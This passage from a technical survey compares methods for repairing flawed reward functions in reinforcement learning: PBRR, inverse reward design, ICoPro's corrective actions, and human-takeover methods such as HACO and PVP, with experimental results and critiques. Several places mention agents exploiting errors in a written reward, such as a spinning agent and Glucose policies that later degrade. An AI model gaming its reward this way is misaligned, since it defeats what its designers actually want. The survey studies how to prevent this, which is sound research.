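They also tried written rewards that score good behaviour too low. In the tomato grid, the new reward penalized visits to three of the nine tomatoes. PBRR still came close to the best possible return, but it needed more comparisons. In Traffic, they removed the part of the true reward that rewards speed, and PBRR repaired it with one round of comparisons. In Pandemic, they made the penalty for critical cases 20 times too small, and PBRR again learned from fewer comparisons than the method that starts from scratch. The Traffic and Pandemic rewards each differ from the true reward in only one component, so they may be easier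 to repair than a reward that a designer got wrong in several ways.

When the written reward was a random neural network, PBRR did not get close to the best return. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that learning from scratch is probably better when no informative reward is available. RRM, in contrast, worked with random priors in its robot task.

The researchers tested noisier choices only in the tomato grid. They divided every difference in return by a temperature before applying the Bradley-Terry model. A temperature of 1.1 had no effect on performance, but a temperature of 2 reduced it. At a temperature of 2, the simulated person is right only 75% of the time about a pair they would normally judge correctly 90% of the time. Random noise does not imitate systematic mistakes, which real people may also make, for example if everyone overlooks the car on the ramp.

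A repaired reward should also work for agents other than the one that helped to repair it. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used the repaired rewards to train new policies from different random seeds, and these policies were near-optimal in Traffic, Glucose and Pandemic. Training for longer than during the repair improved the Pandemic policy and did no harm in Traffic. In Glucose, true return eventually declined, apparently because the repaired reward still contains an error that policies can learn to exploit with more training. They recommend training new policies for the same number of steps as during the repair, which avoids the decline but does not correct the error.

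### What the theorems guarantee

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove two main results about PBRR. The first bounds its cumulative regret, the total return lost over T rounds by trying policies worse than the best one. Ignoring logarithmic factors, this total grows no faster than √T, so the bound on the average loss per round halves when the number of rounds quadruples. Earlier theory for comparisons of whole episodes gives the same rate.

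This bound assumes that an episode's true return is a weighted sum of known features and that the choices follow the Bradley-Terry model. It applies to a more cautious version of PBRR, which keeps track of every policy that could still be the best. If comparing the current policy with the reference policy would reveal too little, this version compares the two candidates whose difference is most uncertain. The calculation is intractable in the four main tasks, so the researchers left this safeguard out, and the bound does not cover those experiments.

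They ran the cautious version on three tiny random problems, each with six states, three actions and 729 possible policies. In the second half of the 50,000 training rounds, cumulative regret grew more slowly than √T. To get this result, they had to shrink the theorem's margin of uncertainty drastically, because with the full margin the algorithm never ruled out any policy. The best policy stayed among the candidates throughout, but the theorem no longer guarantees this with the smaller margin.

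The second result covers the version without the safeguard. If the trained policy is the same in two successive rounds, its true return is at least as high as the reference policy's. This guarantee relies on a different notion of regret, which applies to a single episode:

regret(τ) = Σ γᵗ [V*(s_t) − Q*(s_t, a_t)].

Here V* and Q* are V and Q under the best policy, so each term is the expected return lost by taking that action instead of the best one available. An agent that always takes the best action has zero regret, even if bad luck lowers its return.

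The proof begins with a policy that is optimal for the repaired reward. This policy has zero regret under that reward, so none of its episodes ranks below any of the reference policy's. The repaired reward is consistent with every choice the person made, so the person didn't rank any of those episodes lower either. If the person's choices follow true regret without error, the new policy's average true regret can't exceed the reference policy's.

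The experiments do not meet these conditions. The simulated choices were noisy and followed summed reward instead of regret. The theorem requires comparisons that cover every episode either policy could produce, but the traffic experiment sampled only 19 episodes from each. The theorem also assumes that training finds the best policy for the repaired reward, which the researchers acknowledge they cannot ensure. When the reference policy is random, the theorem guarantees only a policy no worse than random, so PBRR's good results with random reference policies are experimental findings that go well beyond the guarantee.

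*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) found that regret describes people's choices between segments better than summed reward does. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) gives an example in which two segments each earn −2 in a task with a reward of −1 per step. Most people would prefer a segment that moves towards the goal over one that moves away from it, but a model based on summed reward predicts that they would choose each equally often.

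That finding only partly supports the theorem's assumption, because PBRR compares whole episodes, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say it is unclear whether people would judge those by regret. They chose whole episodes partly because the two models agree when both episodes start and end in the same state and the environment has no randomness. However, each choice then gives only one judgment about hundreds of steps. In Glucose, they had to cut the 5,760-step episodes into thirds to save memory.

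### The written reward as evidence

PBRR and RRM start with the written reward and look for its errors. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) treat the written reward as evidence about what the designer wants. They assume that designers check a reward in some training environment and keep it if it leads to good behaviour there. The reward may be wrong about anything that environment did not contain.

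Suppose a designer wants a robot to reach a target and stay off the grass, and tests the reward on a map of grass and dirt. The robot later encounters lava. The reward for an episode is w · φ, where φ counts features such as steps on each type of terrain and w gives their weights. Inverse reward design assigns each possible set of true weights a probability:

P(w | written reward) ∝ P(w) · exp(β w · φ̃) / Z(w)

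P(w) is the probability of w before seeing the written reward, and φ̃ contains the average feature counts that the written reward produces in the training environment. A larger β means more trust in the designer's skill. Z(w) sums the same exponential over every reward the designer could have written, so w becomes more probable if the written reward leads to behavior that scores higher under w than most alternatives would.

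The lava count is zero on the training map whatever reward the designer writes. The weight on lava therefore drops out of both the exponential and Z(w), so its probability distribution stays as wide as it was at the start.

The robot must then act on this uncertainty. If three equally likely weights for lava are −10, 0 and 10, their average is 0, so a robot that plans for the average will treat lava as harmless and drive across it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have the robot plan for the worst of a sample of possible weights, so lava counts as −10 and the robot goes around it. In their grid tests, the robot reliably avoided lava when it had a separate indicator for each terrain, but less reliably when the designer's reward used the output of a terrain classifier. They attribute this to the classifier transforming the features non-linearly, which makes it harder to infer which rewards fit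 the behaviour and how uncertain those rewards are.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot that avoids whatever was absent from training will also avoid unfamiliar things that are good, such as a pot of gold. Their method requires rewards that are weighted sums of features, and it has to solve a planning problem repeatedly, which becomes slow in complex environments. They did not test it with human designers.

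Inverse reward design would also infer the wrong reward in the blocked-ramp example. The written reward already produces bad behaviour in the training environment, and the method would treat this behaviour as evidence that the designer wants the ramp blocked. PBRR is designed for that case, but it cannot learn about lava if no recorded episode contains any.

### Asking the designer to choose between rewards

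The final written reward shows only which behaviour the designer considers best in training. It gives little information about which of two inferior options they would prefer, and in a new environment those may be the only options. Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018) therefore ask the designer to choose between reward functions, including ones that lead to inferior behaviour, in *Active Inverse Reward Design*.

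In their example, Alice is designing an assistant that buys flights. She would pay $5 to avoid a layover and $3 to avoid an overnight leg. She writes a reward that penalizes price and layovers, and it correctly picks a $7 nonstop flight. She doesn't notice that it omits overnight legs until the assistant buys an overnight flight. The active method would have offered her a choice between two reward functions, one that picks a $6 overnight flight and one that picks an $8 daytime flight. With the $3 she would pay to avoid an overnight leg, the first flight effectively costs her $9, so she would have chosen the second reward. The program would have learned that an overnight leg bothers her more than the difference in price.

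The program selects each question based on how much information the answer is expected to provide. This favors questions whose answers the program cannot predict but the designer should be sure of. In another kind of question, the program fixes most of the weights and the designer sets the rest, perhaps with sliders. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) used only questions that ask the designer to choose between rewards, citing performance issues with the other kind.

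Mindermann and colleagues tested both kinds with a simulated designer, on flights with 20 features and on a grid with 20 objects. They asked 20 questions per experiment and measured performance in 100 new environments. Well-chosen questions clearly outperformed random ones and ordinary inverse reward design. Even randomly chosen small questions did better than the ordinary method after about five answers. Simple questions about weighted sums were also enough to learn true rewards in which features interact. But no question can reveal the weight of a feature that is absent from the training environment, such as lava.

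One remedy is to use more environments. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), the designer writes a separate reward for each training environment, and the program combines them as independent evidence about the true reward. The designer no longer has to find a single formula that works everywhere, but still has to think of including an environment with lava.

| Method | What the written reward must do | What the designer or another person supplies |
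|---|---|---|
| PBRR | Carry some information about the task | A reference policy and hundreds or thousands of choices between episodes |
| RRM | Preferably point towards the goal | Hundreds or thousands of choices between short segments |
| Inverse reward design | Produce good behaviour in the training environment | A set of features and a model of that environment |
| Active inverse reward design | Nothing, since the questions replace it | The same features and model, and about 20 answers |

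The 20 answers are not directly comparable with PBRR's 361 choices per round. Mindermann and colleagues' program started with the features that could matter and only had to find their weights, while PBRR's network had to learn from the recorded states and actions which steps the written reward scored wrongly.

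## Naming a better action after watching a segment

A person can correct single steps in a recording instead of comparing whole episodes. *Reinforcement Learning from Imperfect Corrective Actions and Proxy Rewards* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) presents a training method that uses such corrections, called ICoPro (Iterative learning from Corrective actions and Proxy rewards). A labeller watches a short segment, picks one state and names a better action, or passes if the segment looks fine. The agent also keeps learning from the written reward.

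ITERS and PBRR change the reward, whereas ICoPro keeps it and changes how the critic ranks actions. ICoPro therefore produces a better agent but no repaired reward that could train another agent. It also requires a finite list of actions and a labeller who knows a better action. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that assuming corrective actions are available is more restrictive than their own assumptions.

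### Three phases per round

1. Data collection. The agent plays for a while, 5,000 steps in most of the Atari games. The program picks segments from the recording at random, and the labeller corrects at most one state in each. A segment has 25 steps in Atari and 10 in the driving task.
2. Fine-tuning. The critic trains on all the corrections collected so far, without any reward, until its top-ranked action matches the labeller's in more than 98% of the corrected states.
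3. Propagation. The critic trains on the written reward again and keeps training on the corrections at the same time.

In the third phase, the Bellman update carries the effect of a correction back to the steps that lead to the corrected state. But the update also pulls the critic back towards the ranking that the written reward implies. The recording can't counter this pull, because the agent never took the action that the labeller named. The corrections therefore have to stay in the training data. When Jiang and colleagues dropped them from the third phase, the agents did worse.

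### The margin loss

To learn from a correction, the critic must rank the labeller's action, a_L, above the others. The margin loss measures how far it is from doing so:

L = max over a of [Q(s, a) + l(a_L, a)] − Q(s, a_L)

The margin l is 0 for the labeller's own action and 0.05 for every other action.

Suppose the agent's car is closing in on another one. The critic assigns a value of 1.00 to "faster" and 0.90 to "slower", and the labeller names "slower" as the better action. With a margin of 0.05, the loss is max(1.00 + 0.05, 0.90) − 0.90 = 0.15. Training lowers the value of "faster" and raises the value of "slower". If they move equally, the loss reaches zero when "faster" is at 0.925 and "slower" is at 0.975, a difference equal to the margin. The loss depends only on the difference between the two values, so 100.00 and 99.90 would also give a loss of 0.15.

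The idea is older than ICoPro. Kim, Farahmand and colleagues (2013), in *Learning from Limited Demonstrations*, turned an expert's examples into constraints on the values an agent learns, so that even a few inaccurate examples could help. Hester, Vecerik and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations*, combined the margin loss with the Bellman update in a method called DQfD. They explain that the margin loss alone would not tie the value of one state to the value of the next, while the Bellman update alone would spread the critic's arbitrary estimates for actions that the demonstrator never tried.

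DQfD assumes the environment's reward is correct and uses demonstrations to learn faster. In ICoPro the reward may be wrong, so the two losses can conflict throughout training. Under the written reward for the spinning agent, a turn has a value of 0 and a forward step has a value of −1 in most states, so a correction to "forward" has to overcome a gap of 1 in every round. Jiang and colleagues weight the two losses equally. They suggest other weights if one signal is likely to be worse, but a designer would have to know which one.

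### Pseudo-labels for the states nobody corrected

Corrections cover very few states, so the program adds more labels. At the start of the third phase, it freezes a copy of the newly fine-tuned critic. In every state without a correction, the copy's top-ranked action becomes a pseudo-label, which the margin loss treats like a human label. If a correction has trained the critic to rank slowing down first behind one car, the critic may now rank it first behind other cars too. The pseudo-labels protect that ranking while the agent learns from the written reward. In most tasks, the program replaces the copy with a newer one halfway through the phase.

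The pseudo-labels help more when corrections are scarce. In the game Boxing, removing them lowered the score from 61.5 to 48.2 with 2,000 corrections from the labeller, and from 61.4 to 40.6 with 500.

However, a pseudo-label contains no new information from the person. In a state unlike any that the labeller corrected, the copy's top-ranked action is the one it learned from the written reward, and the pseudo-label reinforces that action even if it is bad. Pseudo-labels also reinforce a bad action when the labeller overlooks it and passes the segment.

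### Scores on Atari games

In the large experiments, the labeller was another agent that had trained for longer. In each segment, it corrected the action in the state where its critic estimated the largest gain from a different action. It corrected at most 1% of the agent's steps in any task, but a person in its place would have to watch far more steps than that. In Boxing, 2,000 segments of 25 steps make up a tenth of the 500,000 steps that the agent played.

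The table shows average game scores with the larger of two label budgets. "Corrections alone" is ICoPro without its third phase.

| Game | Corrections | Written reward alone | Corrections alone | Both (ICoPro) | Labeller |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing | 2,000 | 2.0 | 25.0 | 61.5 | 66.1 |
| Seaquest | 8,000 | 707 | 790 | 1,275 | 1,072 |
| Alien | 8,000 | 1,320 | 2,067 | 2,360 | 2,909 |
| Hero | 16,000 | 19,414 | 13,259 | 23,344 | 26,866 |

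Jiang and colleagues count a score as matching the labeller's if the two are within one standard deviation of each other. By this criterion, ICoPro matched the labeller in six of the seven harder games. In Seaquest it scored about 200 points higher than the labeller, which is less than the labeller's standard deviation of 225. The agent could outscore the labeller because the labeller had not necessarily finished learning and the agent could also learn from the reward.

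Hero was the exception. It has 18 actions and long episodes, and 16,000 corrections were not enough. With 8,000, ICoPro scored 17,863, less than the agent that had only the written reward. A small number of corrections can therefore do harm, even when they come from a much stronger player. In Alien, the written reward seems to have added nothing, because an agent that only copied the labels from ICoPro's training matched ICoPro's score of 2,360.

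These games provide little evidence about correcting a bad reward. The written reward was the sign of the game's points, so in Hero it was the same for rescuing a miner, worth 1,000 points, as for shooting a critter, worth 50. But the simulated labeller had learned from this same reward, so its corrections passed on experience gained with it. In Boxing, the labeller had trained for 10 million steps, 20 times as many as the agent. The written reward alone was therefore enough to reach a score of 66, and the agent that scored 2 mainly needed more practice.

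### Five rewards for one highway

The driving task separates the two signals better. The agent drives on a five-lane highway and can speed up, slow down, change lanes or do nothing. The simulated labeller had learned from a reward that gave 1.5 for high speed and 0.2 for a lane change, and subtracted 0.5 for low speed and 1.7 for a crash. Jiang and colleagues trained agents on this reward and on four others. One of the four gave 2 for speed and subtracted only 1 for a crash, and two depended only on crashes.

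With 1,500 corrections, ICoPro came close to the labeller's driving under all five rewards, while agents trained only on the written reward learned erratically and often settled on worse driving. Agents trained on corrections alone matched the labeller's speed and frequency of lane changes. Adding the written reward helped with crashes and distance travelled, perhaps because every version of the reward penalized crashes. The results were similar with a more cautious labeller, which crashed in 2% of episodes instead of 10%.

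A version of DQfD adapted to the same corrections did about as well as ICoPro on the highway task. The DQfD version lacked ICoPro's fine-tuning phase and pseudo-labels, so those additions showed an advantage only in the harder Atari games.

### Random and weaker corrections

Jiang and colleagues then replaced some of the corrections with random actions in the highway, Boxing and Seaquest tasks. ICoPro still performed well as long as fewer than a quarter of the corrections were random. When half were random, the agent performed much better than a labeller that acted randomly just as often.

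They also used labellers with less training, which chose worse states to correct as well as worse actions. In Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, the weakest labeller scored about −15, but the agent trained on its corrections still scored above 10. Collecting more corrections from a bad labeller sometimes lowered the agent's score, which did not generally happen with random errors. This is probably because random errors partly cancel out, whereas a weak player repeats the same mistakes, so more labels reinforce those mistakes in the agent.

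### Corrections from people

People also trained agents on the highway, in Pong and in Seaquest, with fewer than 500 corrections each. They read instructions and watched an example video, but did not have to play first. The interface showed them what happened before and after each state, so they could see a crash and then correct the action that caused it.

| Task | Measure | Copying the labels alone | ICoPro with the same labels |
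|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | Share of episodes with a crash | 0.41 | 0.22 |
| Highway | Average speed (range 19 to 30) | 27.9 | 29.0 |
| Pong | Score | −11.3 | 7.8 |
| Seaquest | Divers rescued per episode | 2.1 | 3.2 |

On the highway, the written reward only penalized crashes, while the instructions said to drive as fast as possible without crashing. Jiang and colleagues say they could never get such fast overtaking from this reward alone. But the car crashed in more than a fifth of episodes, so it had not learned what the instructions asked for. The simulated labeller crashed half as often, at an average speed of 24.

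The game Seaquest provides the best evidence that corrections can supply an objective missing from the reward. The player steers a submarine, shoots fish and should rescue divers, but the written reward doesn't properly reward rescues. The agent trained with human corrections rescued 3.2 divers per episode after 100,000 steps, compared with 1.9 for the simulated labeller, which was trained on the written reward for 4.6 million steps. These averages are over 50 test episodes, which show how much an agent's results vary between episodes but not how much they would vary with other labellers.

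### Do the two signals err in different places?

Jiang and colleagues argue that the combination works because the written reward and the labeller are usually wrong about different states, so the labeller can correct errors in the reward, and the reward weakens the effect of the labeller's mistakes.

Suppose there are two possible actions and each signal favours the wrong one in 10% of states. If the errors are independent, both signals are wrong in 1% of states and they disagree in 18%. If the errors fall in the same states, both are wrong in 10% and they never disagree, so the second signal corrects nothing.

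*Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) studies a related problem, in which an agent has two conflicting reward functions. If errors are rare and independent, then wherever the two functions give a feature different weights, one of the weights is probably right. The agent can't tell which one, so the method keeps a range of possible rewards open, and the agent can ask before it does anything irreversible. ICoPro doesn't keep such a range. Fine-tuning makes its critic adopt nearly every correction, including the wrong ones, and the written reward can only counteract them afterwards. Krasheninnikov and colleagues also warn about two sources that agree on undesirable behaviour, because the more an agent trusts their agreement, the less protected it is when both are wrong.

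The blocked on-ramp would be such a case if the labeller could not see the ramp and passed the segment. The pseudo-labels would then reinforce staying parked.

The experiments do not test this possibility directly. Random corrections are independent of the reward's errors by design, so the tests that use them assume the condition the argument needs. The Atari labellers had learned from the same reward as the agent and shared its omissions, but the researchers measured success by game score, which would not reveal anything the score also omits. In Seaquest, for example, a labeller trained on the written reward had little reason to teach the agent to rescue divers.

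Theory also gives some reason for caution. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) examines what a source of data leaves open about the true reward even when the data are perfect. It proves that two sources together narrow the possibilities further than either does alone if each settles something the other leaves open. But most sources seem to leave similar things open within a single environment. The theorem is about ambiguity rather than mistakes, so it applies to ICoPro only by analogy.

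*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) proves that errors in a proxy reward can be harmful, harmless or helpful, depending on the initial policy and the learning algorithm. The proof covers policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly, whereas ICoPro learns Q-values. Still, the result suggests that comparing the reward's errors with the labeller's may not be enough to predict how well the reward and the labels combine. Jiang and colleagues leave open which assumptions about the two signals would guarantee an improvement.

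### Why PVP did poorly with these corrections

Jiang and colleagues also adapted Proxy Value Propagation (PVP), a method for learning from human takeovers. *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation* (Peng, Mo and colleagues, 2025) describes PVP, which uses no reward and trains the critic to assign a value of +1 to the person's action and −1 to the agent's rejected action. In Boxing, the adapted version scored 7.8, or 13.4 with the written reward added, while ICoPro scored 61.5. In Hero, both versions scored less than half as much as an agent with only the written reward.

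Jiang and colleagues blame PVP's fixed values of −1 and +1, which do not fit rewards of different sizes. Suppose the written reward leads to values of 8.2 for "right" and 8.0 for "left", and the labeller names "left". The margin loss is satisfied with 8.075 for "right" and 8.125 for "left", whereas PVP pulls "right" towards −1 and "left" towards +1. If the values reach −1 and +1 and the previous step earns no reward, the Bellman target for that step falls from about 8.1 to 0.99 (with γ at 0.99). The agent then learns to avoid the state, although the labeller only wanted a different action there.

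The change of setting probably explains the low scores of the version without a reward, which this doesn't explain. During a takeover, the person's action moves the car, so its outcome is recorded. In ICoPro, only the rejected action's outcome is recorded. If the best value in the next state is 0.9, the Bellman update pulls the rejected action's value towards 0.89, while PVP pulls it towards −1.

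ICoPro's corrections are also much sparser than PVP's. In one of PVP's original driving tests, people controlled the car for 37% of the steps, and PVP could treat the steps where they left the agent alone as approved. In ICoPro, nobody watched most of the steps that have no correction.

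## Taking over the controls and learning from it

In shared control, a person and an agent can both steer the same system while it runs, so a correction takes effect at once.

### Who corrects whom

In some forms of shared control, the person does the task and the agent helps. In *On Optimizing Interventions in Shared Autonomy*, Tan, Koleczek and colleagues (2021) used the game's reward to train assistants that correct a player by overriding their inputs in Super Mario Bros. and in Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft. One kind of assistant is limited to a fixed number of overrides per episode and another is penalized for each override, because players may want to stay as independent as possible.

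Correcting a reward requires the opposite arrangement. The agent does the task while a person watches, takes over when it errs and then hands control back. The actions that reach the system come from a mixture of two policies, called the behaviour policy:

π_b(a | s) = (1 − I) π_agent(a | s) + I π_person(a | s)

I is 1 while the person has control and 0 otherwise.

Peng and colleagues use this mixture to limit the share of bad actions during training. Suppose the agent acts badly and the person lets it pass on at most a share κ of all steps. Suppose also that the person controls a share ψ of the steps and acts badly on each with a probability of at most ε. Bad actions then make up at most κ + εψ of all actions. With κ at 1%, ε at 2% and ψ at 37%, the limit is 1.74%. More than half of that comes from errors the person failed to stop, so in this example the person's attention affects the limit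 more than their driving skill does.

### Copying the person

Behavioural cloning, the simplest way to learn from a person, trains a policy to predict an expert's action in each recorded state. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, explain why this often fails. A policy that errs with probability ε in the expert's states can make as many as T²ε mistakes in T steps, because one mistake can take it into states that no demonstration covers. With ε at 1% and T at 100, that could mean a mistake on every step.

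Their algorithm, DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), lets the learner act and asks the expert what they would have done in each state the learner reached. It adds the answers to the data and retrains the policy. The learner therefore trains on the states its own mistakes lead to, and the expected number of mistakes grows only in proportion to the number of steps, T. If it errs in 1% of the states it reaches, it makes about one mistake in 100 steps.

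DAgger can use a weighted random choice at each step of data collection to decide whether the expert or the learner acts. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) argue in *HG-DAgger* that this works badly when the expert is a person. A driver whose steering works only some of the time experiences something like lag and may overcorrect. If the learner always acts, the driver's steering has no effect.

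In HG-DAgger (human-gated DAgger), the person decides when to take over and keeps sole control until they hand it back. The program stores only the person's actions and trains the policy to copy them. Kelly and colleagues tested it on a car that had to weave between stationary cars on a two-lane road. Every method started with 10,000 labelled steps and collected up to 2,000 more in each of five rounds. In simulation, HG-DAgger's policies learned faster and more steadily than DAgger's. DAgger's policies became unstable in the later rounds, as the learner's share of control grew. Kelly and colleagues suspect that the lag the driver perceived made the labels worse. They also warn that HG-DAgger is unsuitable where an expert cannot recognise danger and react quickly.

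### Keeping the agent's own steps

HG-DAgger discards the steps the agent took between takeovers. Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2020) point out in *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation* that a policy retrained without these steps may behave differently from the one the person corrected, and so make new mistakes. Their method, Intervention Weighted Regression (IWR), trains the policy to imitate both the agent's steps and the person's, drawing equal numbers of each. If the person controlled one step in 20, each of the person's steps counts 19 times as much as one of the agent's.

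The extra weight makes sense because people tend to take over at bottlenecks, where only a precise sequence of actions works. In one simulated task, a robot arm must insert a pod into a coffee machine, and a small deviation makes the pod hit the rim. With three operators, IWR succeeded in 87.5% of trials on average and HG-DAgger in 69.6%. In another task, inserting a rod into a ring, IWR succeeded in 87.3% of trials and HG-DAgger in 75.3% with one operator. Without the balancing, IWR's success rate was 74.7%, so keeping the agent's steps was not enough by itself.

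When Mandlekar and colleagues trained IWR on the data that HG-DAgger had collected, it still reached 87.3% in the rod task and 85.6% in the coffee task, so better data does not explain the difference between the two methods. But IWR copies all the agent's steps, including the mistakes that made a takeover necessary.

### HACO learns values without a reward

Imitation treats each step separately and does not consider where an action leads. Human-AI Copilot Optimization (HACO), which Li, Peng and Zhou (2022) presented in *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization*, trains a critic instead, though without using the environment's reward. For each step of a takeover, the critic's loss includes

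Q(s, agent's action) − Q(s, person's action).

When a person takes over, HACO's training raises the value of the person's action and lowers the value of the action the agent proposed. A Bellman update without a reward term spreads these values to other steps. HACO also encourages the agent to vary its actions while the person lets it drive, and penalizes it for triggering a takeover. The penalty is larger the more the agent's action differed in direction from the person's.

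In the driving simulator MetaDrive, HACO's agents reached their destination in 83% of test drives. People controlled 8,316 of the 30,000 training steps, and a session took about 50 minutes. The agents drove cautiously and often gave way at intersections. Li and colleagues attribute this to the supervisors, who usually slowed the car to rescue it.

The loss keeps falling as the gap between the two values grows, and it has no term that limits the gap. Peng and colleagues, three of whom had developed HACO, later ran it with other control devices. People tend to push a gamepad's stick to its limits, and HACO's agents learned from these extreme actions and never reached the destination. Agents trained with a keyboard succeeded in 13.9% of test drives, and those trained with a steering wheel succeeded in 35.5%. Li and colleagues had also used a wheel, so something other than the device caused the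 drop from 83% to 35.5%. The later figures apparently come from single runs, and results that vary this much make any ranking of takeover methods uncertain.

### How PVP works

Peng and colleagues first presented Proxy Value Propagation (PVP) in 2023. Like HACO, it trains a critic without a reward, but it gives the critic fixed target values.

The program keeps two buffers, which are stores of past steps. The novice buffer holds the steps that the agent took by itself. The human buffer holds the steps of each takeover, with both the person's action and the one the agent would have taken. On the human buffer, the critic minimises

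[Q(s, person's action) − 1]² + [Q(s, agent's action) + 1]².

Expanding this loss gives twice HACO's difference plus the squares of both values and a constant. The squares stop the values from growing without limit, and the loss is zero when the person's action has a value of +1 and the agent's has −1.

On the steps in both buffers, the critic also minimises the error of a Bellman update without a reward:

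[Q(s, a) − γ max Q(s′, a′)]²

Suppose a car drives itself straight ahead through states A and B to state C, where a parked van blocks the lane. The agent would drive on, but the person takes over and steers left. With γ at 0.9, the values are as follows.

| State | Action | Source of the value | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | Left (the person's action) | Label | +1 |
| C | Straight (the agent's action) | Label | −1 |
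| B | Straight | 0.9 × the larger of +1 and −1 | 0.9 |
| A | Straight | 0.9 × 0.9 | 0.81 |

(In practice the value at C settles a little below 1, because the Bellman update applies to the person's steps too.)

The −1 does not spread to earlier states because the update passes back only the best value in each state. The agent learns not to hit the van, but it does not learn to avoid the van's lane. That is fine if steering left at C is good enough. If the mistake was driving too fast at B, the person has to take over at B to correct it. According to *Q-OIL* (2026), people tend to step in after progress has stalled for a while, so some of the steps that PVP treats as approved may have contributed to the problem.

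PVP sets values instead of giving a reward for human-controlled steps, because such a reward would teach the agent to provoke takeovers. The agent takes the action with the highest value, without the random variation that HACO adds. People had found an agent with random variation tiring to supervise.

Every training batch contains equal numbers of steps from the two buffers. Takeovers become rarer as the agent improves, and without this balance the agent's own steps would far outnumber the steps from takeovers. Peng and colleagues give the example of pulling away at the start of a drive, which takes only a moment and so makes up a tiny part of the data. Agents sometimes failed to learn it even after several demonstrations.

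### Results in three driving simulators

In MetaDrive, agents trained in 50 traffic scenes and then drove alone in 50 others. The table shows the results for training with a keyboard. TD3 and SAC are ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms that used the simulator's reward.

| Method | Human-controlled steps | All training steps | Crashes in training | Test success rate | Crashes per test drive |
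|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 | 0 | 1,000,000 | 1,740 | 0.70 | 0.47 |
| SAC | 0 | 1,000,000 | 2,760 | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| HG-DAgger | 39,000 | 51,000 | 56 | 0.045 | 1.98 |
| IWR | 35,800 | 45,000 | 52 | 0.465 | 1.46 |
| HACO | 19,200 | 40,000 | 130 | 0.139 | 1.65 |
| PVP | 14,600 | 40,000 | 77 | 0.857 | 0.90 |

PVP had the highest success rate and needed the least help of the takeover methods, with 14,600 steps of human steering, or about 24 minutes at ten steps per second. But success only means reaching the destination, and PVP's agents crashed almost twice as often per test drive as TD3's and more than twice as often as a human driver, who averaged 0.39 crashes per drive.

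When supervisors used a keyboard, PVP had fewer crashes in training mostly because it trained for a twenty-fifth as long, not because it drove more safely. It had 1.9 crashes per thousand steps, compared with 1.7 for TD3 and 2.8 for SAC. Supervisors with a wheel did better, allowing only 12 crashes in 40,000 steps.

In CARLA, a simulator in which the agents learned from overhead images, PVP trained for 24,000 steps, 6,600 of them under human control. It then completed 92% of the route on average and reached the destination in 73% of drives. IWR, the best rival takeover method, had a success rate of 60%, while TD3 never reached the destination after a million training steps. However, the agents were tested in the same town where they had trained. In the video game Grand Theft Auto V, PVP learned to drive in 16 minutes from 20,000 steps, 1,200 of them under human control. TD3 needed 300,000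 steps to drive about as well.

### Which parts of PVP matter

Peng and colleagues removed or replaced one part of PVP at a time. In MetaDrive, dropping the Bellman update reduced the success rate from 0.857 to 0.220, so the labels do little good unless they spread to other states. They tested other changes in CARLA:

| Version | Human-controlled steps | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Full PVP | 6,600 | 0.73 |
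| Without balanced sampling | 2,800 | 0.33 |
| Without the novice buffer | 4,200 | 0.33 |
| With HACO's unbounded difference instead of the ±1 labels | 8,000 | 0.27 |
| With random variation in the agent's actions | 12,300 | 0.20 |

The last version needed almost twice as much human steering as full PVP and still did worst. Supervisors said the car often swerved, which made it hard to respond when the car suddenly headed for the side of the road.

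Five college students also rated the methods on scales from 1 to 5. All had a driving licence and experience with video games, and had completed at least ten successful practice drives with each device. PVP scored 4.8 for doing what the students intended and 4.8 for performance, compared with 4.0 and 3.7 for IWR. On the stress scale, where a higher score means less stress, PVP scored 4.7 and IWR 4.5, a difference that means very little with five raters.

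The driving results also come from few runs. Peng and colleagues ran the ordinary algorithms five times but the takeover experiments fewer times. They give no standard deviation for the rival takeover methods or the altered versions of PVP, which suggests one run each. They also evaluated every saved version of an agent and reported the best one. This favours agents whose performance fluctuates, because one lucky version is enough to raise the reported result. Choosing the best version also requires a score, which somebody would have to supply in a real task without a trustworthy reward.

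### Why adding the reward did not help

Peng and colleagues also tested PVP with the simulator's reward restored to the Bellman update. The success rate was lower than without the reward in both MetaDrive (0.755) and CARLA (0.467). They suggest that the reward may not match what people want.

The size of the reward is another possible explanation. MetaDrive gives 1 point for each metre of progress. A car travelling at ten metres per second covers a metre per step, so with γ at 0.99 the discounted total can reach up to 100 points. When values are that large, a label of +1 no longer marks the person's action as good. Jiang and colleagues made the same objection to PVP's labels when they tested the method on Atari games. SAC's success rate of 0.82 with a very similar reward also suggests that the reward was not especially misleading.

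In the experiment, adding a reward to PVP in this particular way did not improve the success rate. But the version with the reward had fewer crashes in training, 30 instead of 77, so the reward may still have contained something useful.

### Correcting a reward by ignoring it

PVP would fix the spinning agent. A person would take over, walk it to the goal and hand back control. The agent would not go back to spinning to exploit an error in the written reward, because PVP never gives it that reward.

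But PVP also discards whatever the designer got right. PBRR produces a repaired reward that can train another agent, and ICoPro can learn from the written reward in states that nobody corrected. A PVP agent learns the goal only from the person's actions and their decisions not to intervene. In MetaDrive, PVP's agents earned an average return of 354 under the simulator's reward, close to the human driver's 348, while SAC earned 387. SAC's 33 extra points over PVP are a real advantage if the reward is right, but some of them may come from reward hacking if it is wrong.

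The designers' objective was still part of the experiments, because Peng and colleagues told the participants the goal of each task and how the tests would measure success. The participants conveyed these goals to the agent through their driving, along with their own preferences and habits.

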